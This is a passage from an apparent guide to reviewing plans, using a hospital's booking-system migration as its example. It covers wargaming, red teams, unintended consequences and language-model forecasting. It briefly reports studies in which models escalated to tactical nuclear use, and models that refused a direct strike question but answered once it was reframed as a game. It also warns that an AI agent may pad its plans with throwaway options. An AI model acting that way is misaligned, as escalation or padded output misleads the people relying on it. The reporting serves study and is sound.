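For most steps of the plan, the premortem is the best place to start because it takes six hours of staff time and needs no training. FMEA suits the import, which consists of many small operations that can each fail in known ways. STPA is worth two days where people and programs share control and each may rely on another to keep watch, as with the text message and the gradual move from the old system to the new one.

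The scammer remains a problem for all three methods because he can adapt to the hospital's safeguards. A colleague in the premortem may name him, an FMEA team can score the risk he poses, and an STPA analyst can include him in a diagram. But if the hospital announces that its real message will come from a particular sender name, he can read the announcement and copy the name.

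## Red teams and wargames against a proposed course of action

Somebody has to play the scammer and respond to the hospital's moves to work out what he might try next. Military staffs do this in a wargame before a commander approves a plan, or course of action.

### How a military staff plays a plan

Under the US Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, staff draft several courses of action and screen them before the wargame. Each one must be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in its losses and risks, suitable for the mission, complete, and clearly different from the others. The agent's original six steps would fail on completeness because no step covers appointments that patients make during the import.

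Plans can easily appear to meet the last criterion without meeting it. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) describes staffs who habitually write up the one plan they were told to produce and "two throwaways". A reviewer who asks an AI agent for three plans may also get two throwaways.

Staff then play each surviving plan:

1. List the forces on both sides, the assumptions, and the events and decisions that matter most.
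2. Choose an event and describe what their own side does. This is the action.
3. Have another player, usually the intelligence officer, describe how the enemy would respond. This is the reaction.
4. Describe their own side's answer, which is the counteraction, and any extra resources it needs.
5. Record the moves in a synchronization matrix, a table that sets out who does what and when.
6. Change the plan where it failed, and go on to the next event.

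Training slides from the Marine Corps Association add a civilian reaction before the counteraction. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers planning as well as training and executive decisions. British staffs play similar turns.

In one turn of the wargame on the hospital's text message, the project manager plays the hospital, a security officer plays the scammer, and a receptionist plays the patients.

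| Part of the turn | Move |
|---|---|
| Action | The hospital announces the sender name and the date on its website, then texts 100,000 patients a link |
| Reaction | The night before, the scammer texts 20,000 people under the same name, with a link to a false booking page that asks for card details |
| Patients' reaction | Some enter their card details. Others hear about the fraud and ignore both messages |
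| Counteraction | The hospital takes the link out of its text and asks patients to use the web address on their appointment letters |

The scammer can still send a link, but the hospital can now warn patients that any text with a link is fake. The recorder adds two tasks to the plan: rewriting the text and checking that every letter has the right address.

The turn can also change which version of the text looks better. Suppose these invented figures apply to each batch of 100,000:

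| Version | Scammer does nothing | Scammer copies the text |
|---|---|---|
| With a link | 60,000 book online | 45,000 book online and 500 lose money |
| Without a link | 48,000 book online | 46,000 book online and 50 lose money |

The link is the best option if the scammer does nothing, but he can copy a text with almost no effort, so the reviewer should compare the versions in the last column.

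Military staffs often wargame a proposed course of action badly or not at all. Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang blame poor execution on a lack of time (*Wargaming*, 2021). Schuler calls wargaming the least understood part of Army planning and says units seldom practise it (*War-Gaming*).

### What a red team adds

The intelligence officer who plays the enemy usually works for the same commander as the planners and may share their assumptions. A red team is a separate group that plays the opponent or attacks the reasoning behind the plan. At the hospital, someone from the bank's fraud department could fill this role, having seen what scammers do and having no stake in the new booking system.

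Intelligence analysts use related methods. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes it is wrong. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for this after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973. Alternative analysis is a broader term for deliberately working out other explanations or outcomes. A 2004 US law requires intelligence agencies to do it.

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations, compares every piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Suppose the hospital's first clinic texts 1,000 patients and expects 300 bookings in the first week, but gets 120. Before approving the next batch, staff might draw up this table:

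| Evidence | Patients fear a scam | The texts went to wrong numbers | The booking page has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 120 patients booked | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 600 people opened the link | Against | Against | Fits |
| Most left at the screen that asks for a date of birth | Fits | Against | Fits |

The low number of bookings fits every explanation, so it can't help staff choose between them. Nothing in the table counts against a fault on the page, so staff should look there first. However, the 600 people who opened the link may have become suspicious when the page asked for personal details, in which case the second row is hardly evidence against the explanation that people feared a scam. The method also can't favour an explanation that nobody put in the table.

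Tests of the method have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not, on a problem where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts who had learned the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. A table like the hospital's is still a convenient record of who believed what and why, but there's little reason to trust its result over the conclusion of a careful discussion.

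### Assigned and genuine dissent

Devil's advocacy has better support. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups also did better with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to offer a counterproposal. In both cases, the comparison was with expert advice that nobody was assigned to challenge.

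However, De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work generally performed worse. This may be partly because teams argue more when the work is going badly.

In an experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate believed the assigned position. In related work, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for their original view. *How to Make the Best Decisions*, an article in Spirituality & Health (2018), describes role-played dissent as an attempt to get the benefits of disagreement without the dislike it can cause.

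These results are consistent if a devil's advocate is better than no challenge and a real opponent of the plan is better still. A hospital that wants to test the text message should look for a receptionist who already thinks it's a bad idea. A language model told to attack the plan is like an assigned devil's advocate, so people may discount its objections for the same reason, although Nemeth's experiments didn't involve models.

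### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a wargame called Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. It combined computer simulations with live troops at nine sites. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for how American forces would fight later in the decade. The Blue team represented the United States and the Red team a country like Iraq or Iran in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, had publicly promised that Red would have free play and could win.

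Van Riper described what happened in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), and the National Security Archive (2024) published a partly declassified copy. Blue had sent Red an ultimatum and moved its ships into the Gulf, and Van Riper concluded he had to strike first. He expected Blue to intercept radio and telephone messages, so he used couriers for sensitive orders and signalled to pilots with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react.

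Red then attacked with missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015), who interviewed people on both sides, reports that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and that by Van Riper's account it took five or ten minutes. The game's controllers restored most of the fleet and ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship.

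They also restricted Red before and after the attack, according to Van Riper's report:

| Time | Controllers' decision | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before play began | Red could not attack Blue's forces as they deployed | Blue would have had no chance to revise its first orders |
| 29 July | At night, Red could not start a land battle but Blue could | They had too few staff to run full operations at night |
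| 29 July onwards | The exercise director gave orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff | The simulation had to match the live events |
| 29 July and 1 August | Red could not use chemical weapons | It was out of character, and later, Blue's response was too highly classified |
| 5 August | Red's troops on two of four disputed islands had to surrender | Blue did not have enough of an advantage to take all four |

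Kernan defended the controllers at a press conference (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment to test concepts, but that Van Riper had treated it as an exercise to win. Transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours, so the controllers could not let the loss of a simulated fleet stop the rest of the experiment.

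He also doubted that the defeat was realistic. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to the same positions, which put them much closer to Red than the navy would normally fight. Staff had also switched off some of the ships' defences because one simulation had made them fire at civilian aircraft and vessels.

Van Riper partly answers the second argument in his report. After the attack, staff found that Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation. A retired naval officer reassessed the losses without the hits from air-launched missiles, and only one more ship, the cruiser Antietam, survived. But he did not correct for the ships' positions, so the battle remains poor evidence of how many ships a real fleet would lose.

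Restarting the war game was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting and the staff could learn from a second attempt. In Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Zenko also defends the reset, saying the command had a very complex game to complete. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, accepted that Red had sunk his navy and told Zenko he had learned a great deal from it. He later set up at least 20 red teams.

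The later orders are much harder to defend, because they decided the result the game was supposed to test. Kernan denied that his command had fixed anything in advance. Yet in its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command admitted that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge had value only as a training exercise that might have helped staff develop their procedures. That is a fair judgement of what happened after 29 July, but the earlier surprise attack was the most informative part of the game because it exposed a weakness Blue had overlooked.

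### Why the sponsor should not control the rules

Joint Forces Command had developed the concept, chosen the controllers and written the report. It had done something similar a year earlier in a game called Unified Vision 2001. Controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its ideas.

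A sponsor can weaken a test without being dishonest. Each restriction in the table had a practical reason, and a controller who considered them one at a time might have approved them all. But together they removed most of the ways Red could have won.

The sponsor can also favour its own side when it decides what equipment that side has. Blue fired 117 missile interceptors during Millennium Challenge, but the navy would have owned only 50 even if its first deliveries had arrived a year early. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence.

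At the hospital, the project manager might rule that the scammer wouldn't know the sender name, because otherwise the game stops at the first turn. The manager can set that move aside to test the telephone desk, but the record should include the scammer's success and the reason for the restart. Someone who won't be blamed if the text is delayed should decide which moves are allowed. An AI agent that wrote the plan shouldn't also write the scammer's instructions or judge who won.

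### Language models as players

A language model can play a hundred wargames overnight, which no human staff could do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give way, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

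These games included no human players, so they can't show whether people in the same position would have been more careful. The models also had only the information in the prompt, and no lives depended on their choices.

The wording of the task can affect a model's choices as much as the crisis does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which two invented countries compete for a resource. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to launch in the game is therefore weak evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis.

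*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a game from an earlier study. The paper also reviews a set of foreign policy scenarios in which the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

The earlier study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 they had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated, in ways the researchers couldn't predict. Also in 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich used GPT-4 models to write courses of action for a military scenario built on the computer game StarCraft II, and to revise them in response to a person's comments.

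In the most useful comparison with people, also from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and they differed from the experts on individual actions. When a model simulated a discussion among team members, the members agreed far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

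That last result is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to play a particular opponent. Current models may follow such descriptions better than these older ones did, but the hospital would have to check. It could describe a cautious scammer and a reckless one and see whether the model plays them differently.

Models can play well when the rules are fixed. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. But Diplomacy has a list of legal moves and a clear winner, whereas a scammer may do something that a wargame doesn't include.

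Even wargames with human players aren't forecasts. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French military's centre for joint doctrine, describes them as a way to explore choices and their consequences, with no predictive purpose. If a model playing the scammer copies the hospital's sender name in 90 games out of 100, the 90% measures how often that model makes the move when given that prompt, not how likely a real scammer is to make it. The hospital can still use the model to suggest moves, and then ask the fraud specialist which are realistic.

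### Which steps have an opponent

A game is worth playing when somebody can find out about the plan, gain by exploiting it, and change course as it unfolds. For the hospital's six steps, the reviewer might decide as follows:

| Step | Possible opponent | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Export the records | A thief who wants the copy | Ask a security specialist to try to reach it |
| Import them | None | Rehearse on a copy of the system |
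| Switch the website | Someone who sets up a similar web address | Play one turn |
| Text the patients | The scammer | Play several turns, with a different player for each |
| Cancel the licence | The supplier, who may charge for access to old data | Have the finance director play the supplier |
| Delete the old database | None | Test the backup |

The supplier's interests differ from the hospital's once the contract is ending, even though the supplier isn't hostile. If the hospital gives notice before it has exported everything it needs, the supplier can charge whatever it wants for access. One turn of the wargame reveals this problem, and the hospital can avoid it by agreeing on the cost of access before giving notice.

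The import has no opponent, because a database doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the plan. Someone asked to play the database could only list possible faults, and a rehearsal or an FMEA would do that more reliably. Patients do change their behaviour, for example by ringing instead of using the new page, but they are trying to get an appointment, so a player told to defeat the hospital would misrepresent them.

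## Plans that change how people and ecosystems behave

Patients will adapt to the hospital's plan, even though they won't try to defeat it. If the new page makes booking easy, some people will reserve two appointments and keep whichever suits them. Receptionists and family doctors will adjust too, and each adjustment changes the situation for everyone else.

### Merton's five sources

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He gave five reasons why people who act deliberately get results they didn't expect:

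- Ignorance. People have to act before they can find out everything relevant. The hospital can't interview 400,000 patients before it changes a web page.
- Error. The commonest kind is to assume that what worked before will work again. A text about flu vaccinations may have gone well last autumn, but it didn't ask anyone to learn a new system.
- What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the intended result so much that they don't consider any others. A finance director who is desperate to stop paying for the old licence may never ask what else depends on it.
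- Basic values. People do what their values require without considering where it leads. Merton took his example from Max Weber: Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then weakened the austere way of life that had produced it.
- Self-defeating predictions. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Merton argued that this prediction helped persuade workers to organise, which slowed the decline. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does nothing to its orbit.

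Merton also insisted that an unanticipated result need not be an undesirable one. If deaf patients who used to rely on a relative to phone the hospital start booking for themselves, the result may be unanticipated but welcome. The hospital may also know that some older patients will struggle with the new page and go ahead anyway. Frank de Zwart pointed out in 2015 that later writers blurred this distinction by replacing Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended". The difference matters to a reviewer because a longer search helps only with effects that nobody has anticipated, and somebody still has to decide whether the plan is worth the effects already known.

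### The Lucas critique

Past data can mislead a reviewer even when they are accurate. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the way economists used statistical models to compare government policies. They described the economy with an equation like this:

next state = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much firms invest when taxes fall. Economists estimated θ from past data and used it to calculate the effects of a new policy. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so θ depends on the policy, and an estimate made under one policy may be wrong under another.

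One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Suppose a firm considers a £100 machine that loses 15% of its value each year, and borrowing costs 14% (the rates Lucas used). The cost of having the machine for a year is the price plus interest, minus what the machine would sell for at the end. Ignoring other taxes, a 10% credit has these effects:

| What the firm expects | Calculation | Cost for the year |
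|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | 100 × 1.14 − 100 × 0.85 | £29.00 |
| A permanent credit | 90 × 1.14 − 90 × 0.85 | £26.10 |
| A credit this year only | 90 × 1.14 − 100 × 0.85 | £17.60 |

A permanent credit saves only £2.90, because it also makes next year's new machines cheaper and so lowers the resale value of this one. A one-year credit saves £11.40, which gives firms a strong reason to buy now. An economist who had only observed permanent credits would badly underestimate how much firms would buy under a one-year credit.

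Firms may also put off investing in years without a credit if they expect one soon. Lucas calculated that when a credit is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on could have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method predicted. In the extreme case, where the credit is on every other year, it could have about seven times the predicted effect. He thought the 4.5 figure would be somewhat lower if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

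Lucas accepted that the models were good at forecasting the next few quarters. He thought this was largely because forecasters kept correcting their estimates as new data came in, which doesn't help with comparing untried policies. Keynesian economists replied that changes in expectations were not the main cause of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The critique is a reason to doubt an old estimate, but it can't be used to predict in general how large the error will be.

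The hospital could make the same mistake if it assumes patients will miss appointments as often as they did under the old system. Suppose 8% miss them when they have to ring up to book or cancel, so a clinic with 100 places books 108 people and about 99 arrive. If the new page tempts people to reserve appointments they may not need, the share could rise to 15%, and only about 92 would arrive. If easy cancellation cuts it to 3%, about 105 would arrive for the 100 places.

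Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them "into their confidence", because people respond more predictably to a rule they understand. If the hospital tells patients how far ahead appointments will appear and what happens if they miss one, they at least have the same rules in mind as the person forecasting their behaviour.

### Running a simulated town

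In the 1970s and 1980s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues studied how people manage systems that keep changing in response to them. In their best-known experiment, participants spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, deciding on taxes, housing, working conditions and leisure facilities. The researchers told them only to make sure the town prospered. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes a simulation of more than 2,000 linked variables, which participants governed over eight two-hour sessions. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post about his work, many of the 48 mayors ruined the town.

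In a related simulation, participants ran Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, and had six chances to intervene over ten years. A famine typically came in month 88, according to *The Logic of Failure*, a talk about Dörner's book of that name. Participants had improved food and medical care, and the population grew until it needed more food than the region could produce. Dörner's article *The Logic of Failure* (1990) describes a real case from West Africa in which wells and control of the tsetse fly, which carries a cattle disease, allowed herds to grow beyond what the land could feed. In a simulation based on similar problems, participants couldn't see the groundwater level directly, so they could keep drilling wells while the water ran out.

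*Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (Dörner, 1983) compared the most and least successful participants. Both groups asked similar questions at first, but the successful participants later asked fewer, more detailed ones and often repeated the answers to themselves. They worked out what they wanted for the town and kept roughly the same priorities from one session to the next. They also made more decisions and supported each main measure with others; for example, they might pair a new housing scheme with a way to pay for it.

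The least successful participants took up whichever problem was most obvious and dropped it when another appeared. Some responded to setbacks by making threats, dismissing people en masse or trying to hand the problem to someone else.

Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor education explained the difference. *Complex Problem Solving*, a 2017 review by Dörner and Joachim Funke, instead emphasises staying calm and switching easily between analytic and holistic thinking, again citing Lohhausen. But Buchner points out that later studies found links between intelligence and success in some simulations. Self-confidence was also associated with success in Lohhausen, perhaps partly because participants had to ask an experimenter for every piece of information. Comparing only the best and worst participants also makes cause and effect hard to separate, since a mayor whose town is collapsing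 has more reason to jump from problem to problem.

Dörner's team trained some of the mayors in ideas such as feedback and critical variables. The trained mayors found this moderately helpful but did no better than the others. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to gain much from learning the vocabulary of complex systems without applying it to the details of a particular plan.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

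Macquarie Island lies between Australia and Antarctica. Sailors and seal hunters brought cats there in the early nineteenth century and rabbits in the 1870s. By the 1970s the rabbits had stripped much of the vegetation. In 1978 the island's managers released the myxoma virus, which causes a fatal rabbit disease, and the rabbit population fell from roughly 130,000 to under 20,000 over the next decade.

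With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats killed more of the island's seabirds. The managers began removing the cats in 1985 and shot the last known one in 2000. Within a few years there were more than 100,000 rabbits again.

In 2009 Dana Bergstrom and colleagues published an analysis of rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images. They concluded that the cats had kept rabbit numbers down, and that removing the cats had caused rapid damage across the island. They estimated that the vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island by 2007, and that further conservation work would cost more than 24 million Australian dollars.

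John Dowding and colleagues disputed this later that year, arguing that a major reason for the growth in rabbit numbers was that managers had released less virus at about the time the last cats disappeared. Bergstrom's team then tested both explanations against virus releases from 1991 to 2006 and two sets of estimates of the rabbit population. The absence of cats had a clear effect with both sets. The virus had a small effect with the lower estimates and no significant effect with the higher ones.

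That reply supports the view that the cats helped limit the rabbits, but it can't show by how much. The two changes overlapped on one island, and there was no similar island where managers had removed the cats but kept releasing the virus at the old rate. Rabbit numbers were also high in the 1970s, when the cats were still present, so cats alone had not kept the population small.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the damage was a surprise. Bergstrom and colleagues described it as inadvertent and called for risk assessments that plan for indirect effects. Liz Wren of Tasmania's parks service told the Associated Press in 2009 that the authorities had known from the beginning that removing the cats would increase rabbit numbers. She said the alternative was to accept the cats' known damage to seabirds for fear of other effects. On that evidence, the managers expected more rabbits but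 relied too much on the virus to limit the increase. A plan that relies on a virus to control rabbits needs to set the number of rabbits at which somebody acts and have a second method ready in case the virus fails.

The managers later targeted rabbits, rats and mice together. They spread poison bait from helicopters, hunted the remaining rabbits with dogs, and declared the island free of all three species in 2014.

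### The Hanoi rat bounty

People can exploit a payment much faster than a rabbit population can grow. In 1902, the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats from the city's new sewers would spread plague. Hired rat catchers killed more than 20,000 in one day that June, but many remained. The authorities then offered the public one cent for each rat's tail, which spared officials from disposing of the bodies.

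Hunters turned in large numbers of tails. Officials then began to see live rats without tails, apparently because hunters had released them to breed. They cancelled the bounty after also finding people on the edge of the city who were raising rats to collect it. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode from colonial records in a 2003 article. Nobody knows what share of the tails came from farmed rats, so the records don't establish that the bounty increased the city's rat population.

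In the more famous version, British officials in Delhi pay for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the reward, and the breeders release them when the payments stop. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. Something like it may have happened, since British officials in India did pay rewards for dead snakes. But historians have not produced a colonial record of the Delhi breeders or the release, so the Hanoi case is the better one to cite.

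For any payment or target, a reviewer can ask how someone could earn or meet it without producing the intended result. Suppose the hospital gives its receptionists a bonus for every online booking. Receptionists could enter phone bookings through the public page, which would raise the online share without reducing the number of patients who call.

### How often interventions have serious surprises

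The Macquarie Island and Hanoi plans are well known because they went wrong. A reviewer can't estimate from such cases how often plans fail this way, and reading only these cases may make every intervention look foolish.

Some of the best counts of side effects come from biological control, which uses one species to suppress another. In 2014 Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 insects and other agents released against weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. The worst exceptions were a moth that attacks native cacti and a weevil that attacks native thistles in North America. As with the rabbits, somebody could foresee the weevil's effect and chose to accept it. Tests before its release had indicated that it could feed on native thistles, but few people valued those plants at the time.

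The rate is higher if any attack on a native insect counts as harm. In 1997 Bradford Hawkins and Paul Marino found that 50 of 313 parasitic insect species introduced to North America, or 16%, also attacked native insects. These attacks didn't necessarily reduce native populations, though, and researchers had probably missed others.

In 2016, Holly Jones and colleagues reviewed the removal of invasive mammals from islands and found benefits for 596 populations of native animals and harm to eight. These results are encouraging for projects like the one on Macquarie Island, but the researchers set out to find benefits, and damage to vegetation would not appear in a count of animals.

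These low rates also come from a field where specialists often test an agent on other species before releasing it, so they don't justify skipping a review. Hospital software is a closer comparison for the booking system, and its surprises seem to be common. In 2007 Joan Ash and colleagues reported a telephone survey of 176 US hospitals that used computers to order drugs and tests. The hospitals had experienced all eight types of unintended problem that the researchers asked about, including extra work, disrupted routines and poorer communication. At least 72% of respondents considered the types ranked most severe to be moderately to very important. The survey relied on one person's impressions at each hospital and didn't count injured patients. It suggests that the hospital should expect the booking system to change its staff's work in awkward ways, but it doesn't show that a disaster is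 likely.

### Tracing how patients and staff will adapt

A reviewer can look for changes in behaviour in four steps:

1. Name everyone who could save time, money, effort or worry by acting differently once the plan is under way. Include people outside the organisation, and people who will avoid the new arrangement as well as those who will use it.
2. Follow each change in behaviour to see whether it forms a feedback loop, a chain of effects that comes back to strengthen or weaken its own cause. Draw it with arrows on paper.
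3. Estimate how long each effect takes to become visible, and to whom.
4. Choose a sign that appears earlier than the harm. Write down the level that calls for action, who checks it, and what that person will do.

Suppose a clinic with a four-week wait has 100 places a week and 100 new patients a week who each need one. If 10% of them book a second appointment and never cancel it, the clinic receives 110 bookings a week for 100 places. After ten weeks, the 100 extra bookings have added a week to the wait for new patients. The longer wait gives more people a reason to book twice. If 20% do, the wait grows by another week in only five weeks. Staff who watch the average wait will notice the problem late, but they can count patients with two bookings from the first day.

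For the invented hospital, the four steps might produce this table:

| Who adapts, and why | What follows | When it becomes visible | Early sign and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients book twice because they fear a long wait | Waits grow, so more patients book twice | About ten weeks | Over 3% have two bookings at one clinic: the booking manager limits them to one |
| Patients who find the page difficult put off booking | The telephone desk gets quieter, which looks like success | Months, when their illness is worse | Bookings by people over 75 fall 10% below last year's: receptionists ring those who are due |
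| Receptionists keep a private diary because they don't trust the new system | The two diaries disagree and patients arrive for the same slot | Days or weeks | Staff enter many bookings together at the end of the day: the supervisor asks what the system is getting wrong |
| Family doctors mark more referrals as urgent to avoid the queue | Urgent places fill up, so truly urgent patients wait | Weeks | The urgent share rises by a fifth: a consultant reviews a sample and contacts the doctors |

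The levels are starting guesses that staff would need to compare with last year's records. The responses can also change behaviour. For example, a limit of one booking might lead patients to reserve a second appointment under a relative's name, so the booking manager should check for that.

The reordered plan allows four weeks between moving the first clinic and switching the website for everyone else. If 10% of that clinic's patients book twice, the wait will have grown by less than three days by the time the hospital has to decide on the switch, and probably nobody will notice. The reviewer should therefore make the switch conditional on the number of double bookings, and ask for that number every Monday from week 2.

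## Forecasting how people will respond

The hospital can't count double bookings until its first clinic has moved to the new system, but the reviewer has to decide before then. The same problem applies to missed appointments. Suppose, as before, that patients miss 8% of appointments under the old system. The agent now adds a step in which the new system texts each patient a reminder two days ahead, and claims that this will cut missed appointments to 6%.

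A reviewer can check the claim with a language model in two ways. One is to simulate the patients:

1. Write several hundred patient profiles, with details such as age, job and distance from the hospital.
2. Show the model each profile with the reminder, and again without it.
3. Ask each time how likely this patient is to come.
4. Average the answers for each condition and subtract one from the other. The difference is the predicted effect of the reminder.

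The other way is to describe the reminder and ask directly how large its effect will be, which takes one question instead of several hundred. The answer should include a range, such as an 80% interval, which should contain the result four times out of five.

Simulating people and asking a model directly for a forecast can give different results. The Living Library's *automated social science language models as scientist and subjects* describes an older experiment in which simulated bidders at an auction behaved much as economic theory predicts. When the researchers asked the model directly for the final prices, its answers were inaccurate. The model could usually predict the direction of an effect in the simulations, but not its size.

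### Simulated respondents in 70 survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the first method in a study that Nature published in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and profiles of invented participants. Each profile gave a person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 estimated how each person would answer, and the researchers compared the simulated answers across conditions.

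The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants and found a correlation of 0.85.

The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization of published results can't explain most of the model's success.

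The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A high correlation can hide this overestimate, as it did with some of the robot simulators. The human forecasters overestimated too, according to taz. The economist Steve Bickley points out that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone.

The factor of two comes from people answering survey questions, so halving every prediction may not work for forecasting whether someone catches a bus to the hospital three weeks later. The researchers also tried predicting 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments side by side. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, which makes them the closer comparison for a reminder text.

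Bickley also mentions that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. He expects the largest gaps for people who are poorly represented in online data, a group that may well include many of the patients who miss appointments.

Forecasts of average responses don't carry over to particular people. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that researchers had 27 models predict how 1,511 adults in Serbia would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always choosing the most common reaction would have scored 79.3%. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that models built to imitate particular individuals don't yet reproduce their views. So the hospital shouldn't use simulated patients to decide which real patients need a phone call.

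### Direct forecasts of economic experiments

Early tests of direct forecasts were encouraging. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the effects in one large experiment, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts. *The AI interviewer* cites another team whose models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy.

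In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their experiments and asked for effect sizes with intervals. To keep the answers out of the training data, Vivalt used only papers whose results first became public in 2026 and tested each model only on results newer than its knowledge cutoff. The models couldn't search the web.

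Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions from the registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model received the finished papers. Of the 14,103 questions, 3,068 from 39 papers had a matching result that Vivalt could put on a common scale. Further checks, mainly on whether the question and the published result concerned the same thing, left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

The common scale is the standard deviation, which measures how much an outcome varies between people. The table gives the mean squared error on the 862 questions from papers that appeared in or after May 2026. This measure penalises large mistakes heavily, and lower values are better.

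| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and an average error of 0.098. Predicting each result from the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. In Vivalt's older data on development programmes, combining earlier studies of the same intervention predicted the next study with a median error of 0.093. This last comparison is loose because the studies are different, and neither benchmark uses human forecasts.

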